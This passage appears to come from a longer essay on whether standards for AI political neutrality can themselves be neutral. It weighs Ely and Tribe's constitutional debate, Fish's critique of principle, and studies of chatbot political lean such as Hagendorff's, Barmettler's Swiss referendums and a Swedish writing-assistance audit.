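Someone has to choose the dimensions on a political nutrition label, just as someone has to choose the sides for balance and the counterparts for refusal symmetry. Critics of neutrality turn this recurring difficulty into a general argument:

1. Nobody can apply a process standard without choosing sides, counterparts, a baseline and a measure.
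2. Nobody can justify those choices without substantive political premises.
3. A standard that rests on such premises is not viewpoint-neutral.

No process standard is viewpoint-neutral if every standard involves choices, those choices need political premises, and such premises make a standard partial. The first claim seems safe, since all four criteria involved choices. The dispute is about the other two.

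### Ely's referee and Tribe's reply

The argument predates chatbots. American judges have to apply constitutional phrases as vague as "equal protection," and voters can't remove federal judges who read their own politics into them. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the legal scholar John Hart Ely proposed limiting judges' discretion by having them mostly leave the choice of values to elected politicians and protect the fairness of the political process. A court would strike down a law that kept some citizens from voting, or one that a majority had passed out of prejudice against a minority without allies, but it would uphold a law that was merely foolish. Ely compared such a judge to a referee, who steps in when one team gains an unfair advantage but not when the wrong team scores. A developer that checks how its model handles political requests, but not what conclusions it reaches, has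 much the same role.

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, replied that year in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories*. Ely's judge has to tell prejudice from justified disapproval. Burglars lose every vote about burglary, but nobody thinks the political process has failed them. Tribe asked what distinguishes laws that burden gay people from laws that burden exhibitionists, or laws that burden Catholics from laws that burden pickpockets. He answered that a judge needs a theory of which groups are exercising fundamental rights, which is a substantive theory. The Supreme Court's later record supports him. It upheld a Georgia law against sodomy in 1986 and overruled that decision in 2003. The justices disagreed mainly about what liberty includes, not about who had been able to vote.

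An auditor faces Tribe's problem when she has to decide whether a rule that causes unequal refusals prevents a real harm or just targets conduct the developer dislikes.

Dorf points out in *The Coherentism of Democracy and Distrust* (2005) that conservatives such as Robert Bork used the same objection to Ely for a different purpose. Critics like Tribe thought judges couldn't avoid arguing about values, while Bork's camp thought judges should read the vague clauses to mean only what the people who wrote and ratified them understood. People can therefore accept the objection and still disagree about what should replace a process standard. For example, one critic of "neutral" chatbots may want developers to choose values openly, while another may want chatbots to stay out of politics.

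### Two defences of process

Dorf agrees that Ely didn't derive his theory from the Constitution alone. Ely had argued that democratic participation must be the Constitution's central value because most of the document is about offices, elections and powers. Dorf imagines a constitution that describes every office at length and then ends by declaring human dignity its fundamental principle. Procedure wouldn't be the main point of that constitution, even though it took up most of the text. A reader could also infer from the real Constitution, which divides power among many institutions, that its central value is limited government. Dorf concludes that Ely's argument persuades people mainly because they already value democracy.

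Dorf doesn't think this makes Ely's argument circular. On his reading, Ely was trying to make the best sense of American constitutional practice as a whole, and the public's wide acceptance of democracy is part of the practice that a good theory has to fit. Philosophers call this approach coherentism. Its main weakness, which Dorf also discusses, is that an account can be coherent but wrong. For example, a country that had always kept women from voting could have a coherent theory of representation that left them out.

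Dorf doubts that people who write a constitution can avoid expressing their deepest values in it. But he notes that Ely was writing about judges, and even if the people may put their values into a constitution, it doesn't follow that unelected judges may read their own into its vague clauses. Similarly, an AI developer can't avoid values altogether, but that doesn't entitle it to add its own wherever it likes.

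Frank Michelman, another Harvard constitutional theorist, took up Tribe's puzzle in *The Not So Puzzling Persistence of the Futile Search* (2007). The title suggests that he agrees the search for a purely procedural theory is futile but finds it easy to see why people continue it. His later essay *Why Not Just Say No?* (2014) suggests a reason. In a democracy, majorities impose laws on people who sincerely believe them unjust. Citizens can try to justify this to each other by asking whether a law is constitutional instead of whether it is good, because they expect the constitutional question to be easier to answer. Michelman calls this change "proceduralization."

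Michelman's version of process includes some substance, since the constitution has to guarantee democratic institutions and certain basic rights before anyone can reasonably expect the losers to comply. He also admits that critics may ask why we should assume a consensus even at that level. But changing the question is still useful to people who share only some premises. Ana and Ben may well agree on whether the chatbot put equal effort into their essays, even though they will probably never agree on whether the minimum wage should rise.

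People with different theories can also support the same arrangement. Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms*, Michelman's discussion of Jürgen Habermas and Ronald Dworkin, observes that Habermas's procedural theory allows courts to review laws much as American courts do, while Dworkin's substantive theory doesn't require such courts. Knowing that someone's theory is procedural therefore tells us less than we might expect about which institutions they would accept.

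### Fish's dilemma

The literary theorist Stanley Fish made the objection more general in *There's No Such Thing as Free Speech* (1994) and *The Trouble with Principle* (1999). He argues that a principle such as fairness cannot settle a dispute while it is abstract enough for every side to accept. Anyone who makes it specific enough to decide a case draws on their own commitments to do so, and the principle is then no longer neutral. Free speech is one of his main examples. Every community that protects speech also excludes some of it, based on what the community values. Fish does not regret this. He thinks people should fight for what they believe in and appeal to neutral principles when doing so helps them.

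A standard can't both avoid presupposing a side and give a definite verdict. This is true of many bad standards. Requiring a model to be "fair" permits almost any behaviour, while requiring it to treat systemic racism as dogma is clear but presupposes one side's view.

But some rules can be checked by anyone and don't favour either side. In the PARETO study, for example, each side's case came first in half of the balanced replies, and it's hard to see how that helps either side of the minimum wage debate. Fish could point out that alternating the order expresses a commitment to treating the sides as equals, which is true, but he would still need to show that this commitment belongs to Ana's side or to Ben's.

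### The impossibility argument for AI

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why AI can't achieve it. The closest to Tribe's is that neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility, so anyone who adopts it already prefers some views to others. That is true, and it refutes anyone who claims to be neutral about tolerance, but it doesn't yet show that a chatbot favours Ana or Ben, who may both be tolerant. Fisher and colleagues also argue that the political centre is itself a position. This has little force against a chatbot that writes a committed essay for each side, because that chatbot isn't meant to take a position between them.

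Fisher and colleagues also argue that inaction favours the stronger side. That depends on the baseline, as Raz's example of Uruguay showed, and in any case a chatbot that helps both sides isn't inactive. Sometimes it is unclear whether a reply takes a position. Fisher and colleagues note that if a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, some readers will take that as an endorsement of the figure. A developer could reduce the risk by having the model say that the figure describes current spending and isn't a recommendation.

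Patten's neutral treatment doesn't depend on consequences or intentions, so an auditor can check for it by comparing two replies. This answers a further argument, that nobody can verify neutrality because consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions. Verification may still be imperfect, as the disagreements between graders showed. That limits how confident an auditor can be, but neutral treatment can exist even if it is hard to measure.

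Their technical argument is that the training data and the people who rate a model's answers are biased, and that a model's replies vary at random. Even a model that was neutral on average could therefore be biased in a particular case. Suppose the chatbot's essays score 6, 7, 8 or 9 out of ten with equal probability, whichever side they argue for. Of the 16 equally likely pairs of scores for Ana and Ben, 4 are ties, 6 favour Ana and 6 favour Ben. Three-quarters of the pairs are uneven, although the chatbot favours neither side on average. A developer who promised that every pair would match would usually be wrong, but it could honestly promise that neither side would tend to come out ahead over thousands of pairs.

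### Does harmlessness lean left?

Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Training for harmlessness rewards avoiding harm and treating people fairly, which he regards as central values of the left. Training for honesty makes a model follow the evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where false beliefs are more common on the far right. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against safe and truthful AI.

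If he is right, even a developer that never intends to take sides will do so by training a decent model. The argument depends on three claims that are open to doubt: that the lean comes from the training, that the values belong to the left, and that the facts favour the left's policies.

Hagendorff cites research suggesting that political bias enters mostly after a model has learned from text, when developers train it on people's preferences between answers. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of what such training does inside a model, however, says in its full title that the training provides "shallow alignment" while leaving "partisan structure intact." If the structure existed before this training, the goals of harmlessness and honesty can't be its only source. The two findings may be compatible, since later training could change which of a model's existing tendencies appear in its answers.

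The claim about values is weaker, because concern about harm is not limited to the left. An opponent of abortion thinks it harms a child, a supporter of longer prison sentences wants to protect victims of crime, and Ben may oppose a higher minimum wage because he expects it to cost people their jobs. The sides disagree about who can be harmed, and by what. A developer could write "avoid harm" in its guidelines and still train a fairly conservative model if it counted a fetus among those the model should protect.

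Hagendorff draws on research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that liberals' moral judgments rest mainly on harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. On that account, conservatives share the values developers use but object that developers have left others out. Hagendorff accepts that a "right-wing alignment" might include the missing values, and says the AI field doesn't consider them. That explains how a political lean could arise from developers' choice of values. But developers could choose differently, which undermines the word "inevitability" in his title.

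Hagendorff's point about honesty is sound for settled facts such as human-caused warming, but accepting those facts doesn't require supporting a carbon tax. He also cites a 2024 study by Suyash Fulay and colleagues, who trained reward models (the models that score answers during training) to rate true statements higher and found that this made them lean left. The lean was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Facts alone can't easily explain why training a model to rate everyday truths higher would also make it rate pro-union statements higher.

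Hagendorff supports his case with evidence that left-wing people score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and that left-wing governments tend to reduce inequality and spend less on the military. Even if these findings are all right, they are averages across people and governments, so they don't determine what a harmless chatbot should tell Carla. In relying on some of them, he also assumes what he needs to prove. Lower military spending counts as avoiding harm only if it doesn't make an attack more likely, which hawks and doves disagree about.

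Finally, the lean depends on how researchers measure it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare their views with those of candidates. The models' answers were generally closer to those of left-wing politicians than right-wing ones. The study then asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Among the eight models that answered often enough to analyse, the leftward pattern disappeared, and most were closest to centre or centre-right parties.

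Barmettler used a four-point scale for the questionnaire and a yes-or-no vote for the referendums, and some of the models may have been trained on the results, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a tendency that disappears when the task changes is unlikely to be a necessary consequence of training. Hagendorff could reply that a centrist model isn't truly harmless or honest. But if leaning left is part of what he means by "harmless," the claim that harmless models lean left is true by definition and therefore uninformative for developers.

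### Is the middle neutral?

In October 2026, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* presented a Swedish study's results as good news about bias. The study is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the pre-election audit that found few refusals. Bastiaan Bruinsma and colleagues combined 107 political proposals, such as introducing an aviation tax or leaving NATO, with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief or an Instagram caption. They gave each combination to six models in neutral, positive and negative wordings.

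Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text. On the researchers' scale, a text that gave only the case for a proposal scored +2, one that gave only the case against scored −2, and a neutral text scored 0. For 97 of the proposals, they compared each model's average score on the neutral wording with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The average distances for three of the models were as follows:

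| Party, from left to right | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT Chat Latest | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Green Party | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

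All six models were numerically closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the researchers don't claim that any model supports a party. The university quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle."

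A model's average score can be near the middle for several reasons, some more neutral than others. The model can write balanced texts, as GPT mostly did on 77 of the 107 proposals. Or it can write one-sided texts for both sides, which cancel out in the average. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok produced 12 texts for the proposal, 37 against and 25 neutral ones. Their average score of −0.46 corresponds to mild opposition, but 20 of the texts gave only the case against and 11 gave only the case for.

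A model can also look centrist by arguing for whatever proposal the prompt mentions, since some proposals come from the left and others from the right. On average, the other five models supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83), which left-wing parties tend to favour, and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which the Christian Democrats and Sweden Democrats strongly favour. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals under the neutral wording. That wording may have encouraged support, since the researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro."

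The scale can also make a balanced model seem closer to some parties than to others. Bruinsma and colleagues took the parties' positions from popular Swedish voting guides, which record only complete or partial agreement or disagreement (±2 or ±1), never 0. A perfectly balanced model would score 0 on every question, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers. The distance would be 1.5 for a party that answered "completely" half the time and 2 for one that always did, even if the model favoured neither. GPT may therefore have come out nearest to one party partly because that party gave milder answers.

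The human check on the classifier's labels was also unfinished when the paper came out. A model's answers can also take a middle position on issues and still be hostile to a party. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024), an earlier test of ChatGPT and Gemini, reported average recommendation scores of 7.33 for Sweden's Social Democrats and 2.89 for the Sweden Democrats. The models and the task were different, so this doesn't contradict the Chalmers results, but a supporter of the Sweden Democrats might care more about those scores than about an average distance.

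The political centre also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and suggest that Sweden's politics are further left. A model with the same views on taxes and welfare could then be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States.

A model can also look moderate by rejecting proposals from both left and right. In Barmettler's referendums, Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, so it showed no clear preference between left and right, but it did favour the status quo. When left-wing parties propose more changes than others do, a model that usually rejects change will agree with them less often, even if it favours neither direction. Fisher and colleagues' worry about inaction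 is justified here, because rejecting nearly every reform favours whoever benefits from the current law.

A middle position is neither sufficient nor necessary for neutrality. A chatbot could write excellent essays for both Ana and Ben without having a meaningful average position.

### Premises that both sides share

The phrase "substantive political premises" has two meanings in the general argument. It can mean any premises about what is true, good or just, or only those on which the sides in the dispute differ. Every process standard rests on premises in the broad sense, but they needn't favour anyone. A standard that rests on premises in the narrow sense is partial, but many choices don't require them. The conclusion that no standard is neutral follows only if critics use one meaning throughout.

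Here are some choices that an auditor of the minimum wage essays might make:

| Choice | Reason for it | Would Ana's and Ben's sides disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Both essays must use accurate figures | Readers shouldn't be misled | No |
| Each side's case comes first half the time | Neither side should always have the opening | No |
| The chatbot won't invent crimes by companies or unions | False accusations harm people | Probably not |
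| Evidence about jobs counts for more than evidence about pay | Losing a job is worse than low pay | Yes |
| "Raise it" is paired only with "abolish it" | These are the views that matter | Yes |

The auditor can avoid both choices that divide the sides. She doesn't have to rank jobs against pay if each essay can argue which matters more, and she can run a second test that pairs "raise it" with "keep it." This won't always work, as the individuation problem showed.

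Sharing a premise may also not be enough to make a standard neutral. If Haidt is right, conservatives and liberals both care about harm, but a standard that considered only harm would omit things that matter mainly to conservatives. Developers therefore have to ask what each side would add to the list of considerations, as well as whether each side accepts those already on it. The longer the list, the more often its items will conflict, and the sides may then disagree about which should take priority.

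### Values that don't pick a winner

Ely's referee analogy also applies here. A football association that bans dangerous tackles makes a value judgment, because it puts players' health above a rougher and perhaps more exciting game. The referee can still enforce the ban without deciding who should win. If one team has trained all year to tackle hard, the ban will hurt it more, and its manager may call the rule biased. We would take him seriously if the association had chosen the rule to weaken his team, or had banned only the kind of tackle his players use. Otherwise, the rule is neutral between the teams even though it rests on a value judgment.

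Accuracy is a value, and requiring chatbots to be accurate will hurt whichever side relies more on false claims. But the requirement applies to both sides, and each can meet it without giving up its position on, say, the minimum wage. Patten similarly based his argument for neutrality on self-determination without claiming that self-determination was neutral.

The football analogy fails for political disputes that are partly about the rules. Both teams in a match accept the association's rules, but a user who thinks expert bodies are corrupt will see a standard of accuracy based on those bodies' reports as a rule written by political opponents.

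### Neutrality about stated disputes

The last reply is that a process can be neutral about particular disputes even if it can't be neutral about everything. A judge who owns shares in a bank shouldn't hear a case against it, but she can still hear a divorce. Every judge probably has an interest in some possible case, but it doesn't follow that every judge has an interest in all of them.

The same goes for process standards, as Gaus's relational definition implies. To conclude that no standard is ever neutral, critics would need to show that every standard takes a side in every dispute. Tribe's reply to Ely came closer to this, because Ely's judge had to decide the dispute over gay rights. A critic can do the same for chatbots by showing, for instance, that the grader's idea of good evidence favours one side on abortion. That would be a serious objection to using the standard on abortion,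 but not to using it on the minimum wage essays.

A developer that claims to be neutral only on named disputes makes a modest promise, which companies may find less attractive in advertisements than an unqualified claim to be neutral.

### Who chooses the disputes?

A critic will reply that choosing which disputes to cover is a political act. A developer could promise neutrality on tax rates and abortion but release a model whose answers are based on the assumption that private companies should own factories. A socialist would say that the developer has taken a side on a bigger question than the ones it promised to be neutral about. She would be right that the model isn't neutral towards her view of ownership.

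The developer can reduce the problem by choosing the disputes with a rule that doesn't depend on who gains from it. Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 of their 107 proposals from three voting guides and added only ten themselves. But the guides cover disputes between existing parties, so the socialist's question may not appear. If she objects to the guides, the developer needs a reason for using them, and she can object to that as well. The exchange ends when they reach a shared premise or someone decides without one. Michelman's doubt about a consensus on constitutional basics is a reason to doubt how often they will reach a shared premise.

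People who reject neutrality itself have a different complaint. Suppose Ruth believes that abortion is murder and that presenting two sides of it is like presenting two sides of slavery. A chatbot that gives her a balanced account is neutral between her and a supporter of abortion rights on whether abortion is wrong, but it acts against her view that abortion does not deserve a balanced account. The PARETO participant who denied that there were two sides to school vouchers could make the same objection.

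A developer can't fix this by changing the process, because every possible chatbot acts on some view about how chatbots should behave. A chatbot that argued Ruth's case to everyone would side with her against the people who want balance, as well as against supporters of abortion rights. Ruth's complaint is still correct, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer an openly partisan model. The developer can offer her reasons for balance, such as the value of a source that people on both sides can trust, and she may reject them without misunderstanding what neutrality means.

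### Value-laden, incoherent and arbitrary

Saying that a standard isn't value-free is different from calling it incoherent or arbitrary, though people often move from the first criticism to the others. A standard is *value-laden* if its justification depends on a judgment about what matters. It is *incoherent* in one of the three senses used so far if it presupposes a political side, gives no definite verdict or is inconsistent with the other criteria. A choice within it is *arbitrary* if whoever made it had no better reason for it than for an alternative that would change the result.

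A rule can be value-laden and somewhat arbitrary but still be clear and worth having. For example, setting the voting age at 18 depends on a view about maturity and political equality, but officials can apply the rule to anyone whose date of birth they know. The exact number is partly arbitrary, since most arguments for 18 would also allow 17 and a half, though not 45.

Arbitrary choices can still be politically important. If young voters mostly support one party, lowering the voting age by two years could decide a close election, and the other party would have good reason to ask why the change came now. Choosing the age before anyone knows which party it will help would remove some of the suspicion.

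An auditor who can't justify a choice can also repeat the test with the alternatives. Suppose she has no good reason to divide views on the minimum wage into three groups instead of five. If the same chatbot covers more views under both divisions, her choice didn't affect the ranking. If the ranking reverses, as it did for Carla's two answers, she should report both results, because naming a winner would depend on a choice she can't defend.
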